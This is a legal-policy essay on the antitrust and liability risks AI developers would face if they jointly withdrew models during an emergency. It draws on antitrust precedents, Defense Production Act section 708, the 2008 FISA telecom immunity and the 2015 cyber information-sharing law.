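A pending lawsuit may test how far public statements count as evidence of an agreement. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies mainly on what happened on September 12, when Anthropic's chief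 executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their difficulty is proving that the four committed to anything, since an executive can praise a rival's proposal without promising to follow it. But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or written to be illegal, and the suit shows that consumer lawyers are ready to sue within a week of what looks like coordination on safety.

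### Several developers agree on what to withdraw

In the riskiest version, the official puts the four developers on one call, and they agree which models to switch off and for how long. Nobody would dispute that they made an agreement, so the case would depend largely on which test the court applied.

The plaintiffs would argue for the per se rule. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits under that rule because they are so likely to harm competition. Yet the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college sports cannot exist without some agreement among the teams. The developers would respond that courts reserve the per se rule for practices they know well, and that no court has judged rivals who withdrew dangerous software at the government's request. The developers would have a decent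 chance of persuading a judge, particularly if the shutdown was short and limited to models that could do the specific harm.

Even then, they could not simply argue that the shutdown made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, the benefit has to be to competition, and preventing a cyberattack on a hospital doesn't obviously qualify. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders.

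If the official could have called each developer separately, the plaintiffs would also have a good argument that the joint call was unnecessary because a less restrictive alternative existed.

The developers' best precedent may be *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability, but it accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and a fair process. Developers would have a much stronger defense if they had agreed in advance on a technical test and let independent experts decide which models failed than if their executives had chosen the models on a call.

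Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that comes close to this. In one version, each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The scheme works because of features like binding commitments and compliance checks, which are also good evidence of an agreement.

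Developers can warn each other about an attack and compare its technical signs without agreeing to switch models off. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts some of that sharing from antitrust claims. Each developer can then decide separately whether to withdraw its model.

### Treble damages

A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. Congress tripled the damages to encourage private lawsuits, because victims of a cartel often do not find out about it.

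Suppose three developers agree to withdraw models that each bring in $1 billion a year from business customers, and keep them offline for 18 days. If the customers had paid in advance and got nothing for those days, their loss would be about $148 million, and treble damages would be about $444 million. Each developer would be liable for the full amount. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company that pays the damages cannot make its fellow conspirators contribute. One developer could therefore owe about nine times the $49 million it would cost to refund its own customers.

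The contract terms that limit other claims are also less reliable here, because customers would be suing under a statute and courts are reluctant to let a company use a contract to escape antitrust damages in advance. Arbitration clauses still help developers a lot. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause's ban on class actions even though an individual claim would have cost more to pursue than the plaintiff could recover. But state attorneys general can still go to court and seek treble damages for their residents.

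The Justice Department can also prosecute serious violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years. It would be unlikely to prosecute executives for doing what another federal agency had asked, but private plaintiffs and states would not have the same reason to refrain from suing.

### Why official encouragement is not a defence

The developers would argue that the government asked them to withdraw jointly. Oil companies made a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), but it failed.

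During the Depression, small refiners in the Midwest were dumping surplus gasoline on the market and lowering the price. The major oil companies organised a buying programme in which each bought surplus from particular small refiners. Federal officials had been trying to stabilise the oil industry under a 1933 recovery statute, and the companies said these officials knew about and approved of the programme.

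The Supreme Court reinstated the companies' criminal convictions. It said the companies gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the buying programmes or "tacitly approved them". The 1933 statute exempted companies from antitrust law if they followed a set procedure for obtaining government approval, and the oil companies had not followed it.

This is harsher than *Eastern Air Lines*, where informal government demands excused late deliveries. An official's phone call can therefore help a developer defend against a contract claim but be no defence to an antitrust claim over the same shutdown. Developers can point out that the oil companies were propping up prices, while the developers would be giving up sales to stop an attack. That might persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but the request still wouldn't exempt them from antitrust law. Congress has again provided a formal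 procedure, and a plaintiff could say the developers ignored it.

Developers can still jointly ask the government for an order. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), antitrust law does not prohibit competitors from lobbying together for government action, even if that action would restrict trade. If officials then used a statute to order each developer to withdraw its model, the shutdown would result from the orders.

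### Three ways to make joint action safer

Developers that want to act together without waiting for orders have three existing procedures to choose from.

| Procedure | Could it cover an agreed withdrawal? | Effect on a customer's antitrust suit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the government approves it | A defence under federal and state law | Months, unless an agreement already exists |
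| Justice Department business review letter | Yes | None directly | Often months, though a few days in 2020 |
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No, because the act excludes output limits | For covered research: rule of reason and single damages | Companies can file after they agree |

**Section 708.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Its section 708 lets competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, in these steps:

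1. An official with authority delegated by the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence and obtains the attorney general's approval to consult companies.
2. The government publishes notice of the drafting meetings, and a federal official chairs them. The public can attend unless the subject justifies closing the meeting, and the government keeps a full transcript.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
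4. Companies that join carry out the agreement under government supervision, often through more detailed "plans of action".

A company that follows these rules has an affirmative defence to antitrust claims, unless the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

Section 708 also has a less well-known defence to contract claims. It applies if a breach resulted predominantly from carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency, although the company still has to limit the customer's losses. This is close to the shield a developer would want for a withdrawal, but it does not protect a developer that acts alone in response to a phoned request. Section 707 deals with companies that obey orders under the act.

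The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020 to develop an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies, and the agreement took effect on August 17. FEMA then added plans of action for particular products, including protective equipment and test kits. Three months is quick for a new legal arrangement between competitors, but far too slow for responding to a cyberattack in progress.

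An agreement signed in advance could work much faster. The Maritime Administration has a standing section 708 agreement with shipping lines, under which they plan with the military how to provide ships in a crisis. AI developers could agree on who may call for a withdrawal, what evidence the official must provide, and how to keep hospitals running. The government would have to start that process before the emergency, and most of the work would be deciding which models the agreement covers.

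A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter on whether the department would sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these procedures often take months, and that statements about federal enforcement do not prevent private lawsuits or state-law claims.

The agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. By April 4, the Justice Department had cleared five medical distributors to work with each other and with federal agencies to get protective equipment to hospitals. A week is still too long when an official wants a model taken offline the same day, but a letter obtained in advance could specify what developers may discuss when such a request arrives.

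The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the venture notifies the government. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. Just Security is less optimistic because urgent security work seldom starts with a formal contract. Either way, the act would not protect a joint withdrawal, because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific safety triggers.

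### Guidelines that no longer exist

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Just Security lists several groups that asked for guidance on AI security, including the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally favours less regulation. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November.

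Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a joint withdrawal. Their "safety zones" generally covered collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%, and excluded agreements that were illegal per se. New guidelines would have to specifically address emergency shutdowns, for example by stating that the antitrust agencies will apply the rule of reason to a brief withdrawal that a federal agency requests in writing.

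### Do antitrust fears really hold developers back?

The best public evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Just Security quotes testimony by the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, about distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. American developers want to stop Chinese competitors from distilling their models. Meserole said the forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

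Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of collaboration. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most cooperation between ordinary employees. Anthropic asked for such guidance the same year, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

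I find this fairly convincing on information sharing, since developers have a strong commercial interest in stopping distillation and still avoided the subject. But much of the evidence comes from people who want legal protection. The Just Security authors developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill the authors support. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. None of this evidence concerns a developer that delayed an emergency shutdown because of antitrust law.

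The bill, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced in July 2026, would create an affirmative defence for developers that cooperate on serious AI security risks. A developer would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill would cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI if the companies first notified the Justice Department, which could still ask a court to stop them. As Just Security describes it, the bill does not clearly cover withdrawing a model that customers already use. A developer could argue that a withdrawal is a delay, but it would be better for Congress to state that the bill covers withdrawals.

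Others think that current law already gives developers enough room to cooperate on safety. When Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing procedures allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

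The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements but guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all.

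An exemption looks politically unlikely. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He thinks the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction to the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

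These critics mostly object to a long slowdown that the industry would manage itself. A two-week withdrawal at the government's request gives companies much less opportunity to suppress competition, particularly if an official chooses the models and the end date. Still, the experts who trust the rule of reason are predicting who would eventually win a lawsuit. A developer's lawyer also has to consider the years of litigation before a ruling, and may reasonably refuse to join a group call.

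The official can avoid much of this problem by calling each developer separately and not telling any of them what the others said. But each developer then has to decide without knowing whether its competitors will stay online and take its customers. If that uncertainty makes developers hesitate, separate orders would overcome that hesitation with much less antitrust risk than a group call, if a statute lets the official issue them.

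## Retroactive immunity for phone companies, 2008

In the autumn of 2001, the US government asked American phone companies for urgent help without a court order. Several companies agreed, even though their customers might sue them for it. Congress granted them immunity in 2008, when dozens of lawsuits were already under way. This is the closest US precedent for shielding companies that complied with an emergency request. The almost seven years between the requests and the immunity also provide some evidence of how companies behave when their protection is in doubt.

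### The requests and the letters

Shortly after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for such monitoring. The administration argued that the president's constitutional powers and Congress's resolution authorising force against the attackers let him act without one.

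The NSA needed the phone companies because the messages travelled through their equipment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), the report on an early version of the immunity bill, gives the best public account of what officials told the companies. Officials sent them letters at regular intervals, and the committee read them all. Every letter said that the president had authorised the activity, and all but one said that the attorney general had determined it to be lawful.

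The exception was a letter that covered less than 60 days and cited the White House counsel, the president's own lawyer, instead of the attorney general. It almost certainly dates from the spring of 2004, when James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve the programme because Justice Department lawyers thought part of it lacked a legal basis. A company lawyer who compared the letter with the previous one would have noticed the change.

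The letters, which the committee calls "requests or directives", were closer to requests than to orders. No court had ordered the help, and at least one company refused and faced no legal penalty.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers began suing the following month. By October 2007, more than forty lawsuits were before one federal judge in San Francisco, Vaughn Walker. The customers alleged far broader surveillance than the president had admitted. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a later filing by the digital-rights group that represented many of them, AT&T had installed "splitters" that copied all of its internet traffic for the NSA, and had handed over databases of call and internet records. The government denied that it was searching the content of everyone's messages.

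The lawsuits relied on the Constitution, four federal statutes and state privacy law. Some also claimed breach of contract.

### Why the claims frightened the companies

The customers did not have to prove a financial loss, because Congress had set minimum damages for illegal wiretapping. Under FISA, a victim can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The federal Wiretap Act uses the same daily rate but has a minimum of $10,000. The plaintiffs said the companies had intercepted the communications of millions of people.

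| Damages per customer | One million customers | Ten million customers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (FISA minimum) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $10,000 (Wiretap Act minimum) | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $195,400 ($100 a day from September 11, 2001 to January 17, 2007) | About $195 billion | About $2 trillion |

The Senate committee wrote that the lawsuits together sought "hundreds of billions of dollars". AT&T's revenue in 2006 was about $63 billion.

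A court would probably have awarded much less than $100 billion. Each customer would have needed evidence that the NSA had received their own communications, and several appeals courts let judges refuse to award the Wiretap Act's fixed damages. But directors could not dismiss even a small chance of losing that much. Customers who lose access to an AI model have no comparable right to minimum statutory damages for the outage itself, so the phone companies had much more to fear from customer lawsuits than a developer would after withdrawing a model.

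The companies also had trouble defending themselves. Existing law protected a company that had a court order or the right kind of official certification, but the government claimed that whether any company had helped was a state secret. Under the state secrets privilege, a rule developed by judges, the government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. A company therefore could not show the judge any valid certification it had, or prove that it had never helped.

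### The 2006 ruling in *Hepting v. AT&T*

Tash Hepting and other AT&T customers filed the lead case on January 31, 2006. The government joined the case and asked Walker to dismiss it, arguing that the suit could not continue without exposing state secrets.

Walker refused to dismiss *Hepting* on July 20, 2006. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court had barred a claim over a Civil War spy's contract because the contract was secret. Walker found that *Hepting* was different because public statements by the government and AT&T had already revealed the general subject of the lawsuit. He left open whether secrecy could end the case later, once the customers needed particular evidence.

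He also rejected AT&T's argument that it deserved immunity for acting reasonably. In his view, no reasonable company could have believed that the dragnet the customers described was legal. He was assuming their allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so he made no finding about what AT&T had done. Still, the ruling was a bad sign for AT&T, whose main defence was that it had trusted the government.

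Walker allowed an immediate appeal but would not pause the case. A year later, he ruled that federal law did not stop state regulators from investigating the companies.

### Would the companies have stopped helping?

The Senate committee's main practical argument for immunity was that companies without it "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests". It thought they would insist on going to court first, and that the delay would be unacceptable for the country. Three pieces of public evidence bear on whether the committee was right.

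The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a phone company based in Denver. In May 2006, a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said that the government had asked for customers' phone records in the autumn of 2001. Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority. When he learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, he concluded that handing over the records would violate telecommunications privacy law. Qwest kept refusing until he left in June 2002.

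Nacchio had reason to present himself well because prosecutors had charged him with insider trading. But if his account is right, Qwest refused because the request looked illegal, and a court order would have met its objection. Congress could also have offered immunity, but Qwest was doing what Congress wanted phone companies to do when it passed FISA. The companies that agreed in 2001 did so without the special immunity granted in 2008, perhaps because they thought the letters already protected them.

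The Protect America Act of August 2007, a temporary surveillance law, let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct companies to help monitor foreigners abroad, and protected companies from liability when they complied. The act expired on February 16, 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*. Four days earlier, the Senate had passed a replacement that included retroactive immunity, but the House was resisting.

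On February 22, Attorney General Michael Mukasey and the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told the House intelligence committee's chairman that the country had already lost intelligence. In their letter, published by the Department of Justice (2008), they wrote that some companies had "delayed or refused" to start surveillance of new targets, and that most of the others were still helping but had "deep misgivings".

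The problem disappeared almost at once. That evening, administration officials told reporters that at least one company was refusing to help with newly suspected terrorists. Two hours later they told Congress that the company had agreed, a Democratic official said in the Los Angeles Times' *White House backtracks on claims of lost intelligence*. The next day, the Department of Justice (2008) confirmed that new surveillance would resume "at least for now", but maintained that the government had lost some intelligence because of the delay. Officials would not say how much, and the Democratic official doubted that there had been any significant gap.

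This is decent evidence that legal uncertainty can delay cooperation for a few days, but much weaker evidence for retroactive immunity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Standoff intensifies over spying legislation*, Mukasey and McConnell said the companies feared that the law might no longer protect their help. The companies were worried about what they were doing that week, under a law that had just expired. Immunity for what they did in 2001 would not have addressed that concern, and they resumed cooperating before Congress had passed anything.

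Mukasey and McConnell also wrote that the lack of immunity for past help had caused "significant difficulties" even before the act expired. They gave no examples, and they were lobbying for the Senate bill at the time. In its *FISA Fact Check*, the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, called several claims in the letter misleading. No comparable refusal became public between that weekend and July, when Congress passed the immunity.

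CIA Director Michael Hayden gave the Senate a different kind of example on February 5, 2008, which the Department of Justice (2008) quoted in its campaign for the bill. In 2006, newspapers had revealed that the US government was getting records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Hayden said other companies then stopped helping the CIA because they feared disruption to their business, even though they had nothing to do with SWIFT and their help was entirely lawful. If he was right, they were afraid of publicity, and immunity from lawsuits would have helped only to the extent that it kept their names out of court.

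### The alternatives Congress considered

The House first tried to avoid creating a new immunity. In March 2008, it passed a bill that would have let judges examine secret evidence in private, so that companies could use existing defences that state secrets had blocked.

The existing immunity might not have protected the companies, however. It required a court order or an official's written statement that the law did not require a warrant and that "all statutory requirements have been met". According to the Senate committee, the letters stated that the president had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful. A judge could have ruled that the letters did not meet the existing requirements, which is probably why the Senate wanted a new immunity written to match them.

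Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed substitution, which would have made the government the defendant in place of any qualifying company. The government could have used the company's defences and claimed state secrets, but it could not have relied on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent.

The administration objected that under substitution, companies would still have to produce documents and witnesses, and taxpayers could owe enormous sums. The second objection was serious, since even FISA's minimum damages would come to $10 billion for ten million customers. But the government had designed the programme and assured the companies that it was legal, so it had a weak case for making customers bear the loss. The Senate rejected substitution by 68 votes to 30 in February 2008.

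Other senators wanted to test the companies' good faith. Dianne Feinstein proposed that the FISA court decide whether each company had reasonably believed it was acting legally. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), a report by a lawyer at Congress's research service, describes a later version by Whitehouse. That version would have required the attorney general to certify, with supporting evidence, that the company had a "good faith and reasonable belief" that its conduct was lawful.

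The details of the letters would have mattered under either test. A company might have had good reason to trust the attorney general in October 2001, when officials were warning of further attacks. It might have had less reason to trust a letter in 2004 that cited only the president's lawyer, after two and a half years without a court order. The Senate committee had concluded that the companies acted in good faith, but the final law did not require a judge to decide whether they had.

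Liu describes two more amendments from July 2008. One, by Specter, would have let a lawsuit continue if the judge found the surveillance unconstitutional. The other, by Jeff Bingaman, would have paused the lawsuits until 90 days after the agencies' inspectors general had reported on the programme, so that Congress would know what conduct it was excusing. The Senate rejected Bingaman's amendment 56 to 42 and voted 66 to 32 against removing the immunity from the bill. Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act on July 10.

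### How section 802 works

The act added section 802 to FISA. It requires a court to dismiss a lawsuit against anyone accused of helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that at least one of five things is true:

1. The FISA court ordered the help.
2. The company had one of the written certifications that earlier surveillance laws provided for.
3. The attorney general or the director of national intelligence directed the company to help under a law that allows some surveillance without individual warrants.
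4. The help was part of a programme to detect or prevent terrorist attacks that the president authorised between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007. The company must also have received a written request or directive from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or one of their deputies, indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful".
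5. The company did not give the help that the customer alleges.

The fourth ground is the retroactive immunity. The period it covers ends on the day the government told Congress that the FISA court had taken over supervision of the programme. The wording does not specify who must have determined that the activity was lawful, so it also covers the letter that cited the White House counsel. The company does not have to show that it believed the letters.

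The other four grounds are not limited to specific dates and still apply. Judge Walker at first read the time limit as covering the whole section, but the appeals court corrected him.

The judge must accept the attorney general's certification if "substantial evidence" supports it. The government can meet this low standard with evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. An earlier Senate version would have let the judge reject a certification only for abuse of discretion, and it did not provide for customers to submit anything. The final law lets both sides file relevant documents and argue points of law, but Liu thought a judge could still dismiss a case after reviewing only the attorney general's material.

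If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certification and the evidence in private. The judge's public order can give the result and the legal standard, but not the ground for dismissal. A customer therefore can't tell whether the company relied on the president's letters, obeyed a court order, or gave the government no help.

Section 802 applies in state and federal courts "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it also blocked the claims under state privacy law and for breach of contract. Section 803 preempted state regulators' investigations into companies' alleged help to intelligence agencies.

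Only the attorney general, or the deputy attorney general if delegated the job, can invoke section 802 by filing the certification, and the law doesn't say when they must. This was a risk for companies in the summer of 2008, because a new president would take office in January. Liu pointed out that customers might wait to sue in the hope that the next attorney general would oppose the immunity. The Obama administration defended it, arguing that dismissal would encourage companies to cooperate against terrorism, according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court won't review telecom immunity for surveillance*.

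### The constitutional challenge

Mukasey filed public and secret certifications in September 2008. In the public one, he stated that the claims against the companies fell within "at least one provision" of section 802(a). The customers responded that the section was unconstitutional.

Walker dismissed the lawsuits on June 3, 2009. *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), his decision for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treated as most serious the argument that Section 802 gave the executive lawmaking power without the "intelligible principle" Congress must provide to guide its use. The section lists what the attorney general may certify but gives no guidance on whether to certify it, so the attorney general could protect one company but not another that had done the same thing.

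Walker called this "a close question" and asked for extra briefs. He upheld the law because it was narrow, concerned national security and did not let the attorney general write any rules. He also relied on the Senate committee's report, which made clear that Congress wanted these companies to have immunity.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Walker's ruling on the immunity on December 29, 2011. Its opinion, *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (available on FindLaw), covered 33 lawsuits. The judges found the delegation question easier than Walker had. They thought the five grounds limited the attorney general well enough, and noted that the Supreme Court had struck down only two statutes on delegation grounds, both in the 1930s.

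The customers compared section 802 with the line-item veto, which had let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a budget. The Supreme Court struck down that veto in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) because only Congress can repeal a law. The customers argued that the attorney general was likewise cancelling the surveillance laws in individual lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit replied that those laws stayed in force and that the attorney general was triggering a defence Congress had written. Officials have similar powers in other kinds of cases. For example, the attorney general can certify that a federal employee who is sued was acting within the scope of the job, and the government then becomes the defendant in the employee's place.

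Another argument was that Congress had told the courts how to decide pending cases. In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Supreme Court refused to apply a law that required judges to treat a presidential pardon as proof of disloyalty in the Civil War. But later decisions let Congress change the law that governs a pending case, even to determine who wins. Walker held that Congress had changed the law by creating a new immunity, and that he could still have rejected a certification that lacked enough evidence.

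The customers also claimed the procedure was unfair. Mukasey had campaigned for the immunity, then decided whether to certify it, and supported his decision with evidence they could not see and so could not rebut. The Ninth Circuit answered that he was not acting as a judge, and that officials may hold opinions about the laws they carry out. It accepted the secrecy because the customers knew the five possible grounds for certification and had filed hundreds of pages against them, and a judge had read the secret evidence.

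The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in March 2012. The Court declined on October 9, with Justice Samuel Alito taking no part (Supreme Court docket, 2012). A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it, so the Ninth Circuit's decision binds only courts in its region.

Immunity is supposed to end a lawsuit at the outset, but these cases took almost nine months to be dismissed, and the appeals took more than three years after that. The companies avoided damages and most of the evidence-gathering but still had to pay lawyers for years.

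### The case against the immunity

Critics thought Congress had rewarded companies for breaking the law. Liu quotes Senator Russ Feingold, who called the immunity a "get out of jail free" card that would set a terrible precedent. Congress had set high damages for illegal wiretapping so that companies would refuse improper requests. Qwest had refused, and as far as outsiders could tell, the companies that agreed ended up no worse off.

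The Senate committee accepted that phone companies act as a check on the government, because they can demand the proper documents before they help. It tried to preserve that check by limiting the new immunity to past events, calling it a "one-time response to an unparalleled national experience". For later surveillance, companies would have to follow the procedures in the statutes. The limit is reasonable as written, but one Congress cannot bind the next, and a company lawyer who gets a doubtful letter in another emergency will remember that Congress granted immunity in 2008.

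Supporters also thought it unfair to punish companies for trusting the government. Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, quoted a 1928 opinion in which Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, wrote that citizens should help enforce the law "not faintly and with lagging steps". The facts of that case, *Babington v. Yellow Taxi Corp.*, are not very similar to the phone companies' situation. A police officer had jumped onto a taxi's running board and ordered the driver to chase another car, and the driver died in a crash. The court held that his employer owed compensation for his death. So the case supports compensating people who are hurt when someone helps the police, which is nearer to substitution than to immunity.

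The Electronic Frontier Foundation added that section 802 let everyone avoid responsibility. Congress could say the attorney general had made the decision, the attorney general could keep the reasons secret, and judges could say the law allowed them only a limited review.

Both courts replied that customers could still sue the government. Congress had deliberately left those claims intact, and Hepting's group had already filed a new case, *Jewel v. NSA*. But the government has defences that a phone company lacks. Walker dismissed *Jewel* in January 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*. The Ninth Circuit revived the case the same day it upheld the phone companies' immunity. In 2021 it ruled for the government because the plaintiffs could not prove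 their case without secret evidence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

One group of plaintiffs did win at first. The government had accidentally given an Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, a classified document about surveillance of its calls. In 2010, Walker ruled that the surveillance was illegal and awarded two of the charity's lawyers $20,400 each, at FISA's rate of $100 a day. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in 2012 because Congress had never waived sovereign immunity for that kind of claim. The Specter and Whitehouse amendment would have removed that obstacle for customers suing over the phone companies' help with surveillance, though the government could still have claimed state secrets.

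## Protection for sharing cyber threat information, 2015 to 2026

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress offered companies protection in advance, whereas the phone companies had waited almost seven years for their immunity. A company that spotted an attack could therefore warn others without first working out its legal risk. The Act covers voluntary cooperation against hackers, so it is the existing US shield closest in subject to the hospital example. It protects companies for monitoring their networks and sharing what they find, but not for the steps they take to stop an attack.

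*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on an early version of the bill, explains the reasons for the Act. Hackers had recently attacked Sony Pictures and the casino company Las Vegas Sands. The committee thought fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from monitoring their own networks and warning each other. A company that scans its customers' messages for malicious code may break wiretapping law, and one that shares the results with a rival must also consider privacy and competition law.

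### What a company may monitor and share

A company may monitor its own computer systems for a "cybersecurity purpose", and those of any organisation that agrees in writing. It may then share two kinds of material with other companies or the government:

- A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as how an attacker got past a security control, a weakness in a program, or the harm an attack did.
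- A defensive measure is an action or tool that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as a filter that blocks a known piece of malicious code.

If a developer's logs showed criminals using its model to search hospital networks for weaknesses, the developer could share the criminals' technique and technical traces with its competitors. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat clearly covers attacks on hospitals, but it excludes conduct that "solely" violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion may help explain why AI developers have been so cautious about discussing distillation with each other, since a company that trains its model on a competitor's outputs is often mainly breaking the competitor's terms of use.

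The right to monitor may also be narrower than a developer would like. The committee wrote that companies must be protecting their own networks, or those of consenting customers, when monitoring. If a developer searched a user's conversations for signs of attacks on an unrelated hospital, the user could argue that the Act did not authorise the search. The developer would reply that the Act's definition of a cybersecurity purpose refers to protecting "an information system" without specifying whose.

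Before sharing an indicator, the company must check for and remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which it can do with software. It would have to remove patients' names in a stolen file, for example, but could leave in the attacker's account name. Trade associations told the committee that this duty might keep smaller companies from sharing at all. However, the duty covers only information the company knows is personal and unrelated to the threat, so a company that overlooks a name has not broken the rule.

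### The bar on lawsuits

Companies that follow these rules are immune from lawsuits. The United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) provides that "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" over monitoring that complies with the Act, and it requires courts to dismiss such suits promptly. The same protection applies to sharing or receiving cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

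A company can invoke this immunity without help from the government. The 2015 Act requires neither a certification nor a request, whereas under section 802 the phone companies depended on the attorney general to file a certification. But a plaintiff can dispute whether the company followed the rules, for example by alleging that it knowingly left personal information in an indicator. A judge may need evidence to decide that, so a "prompt" dismissal could still take months.

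The committee's version would have let plaintiffs sue over gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress left that exception out of the liability section it enacted, which made the final immunity broader.

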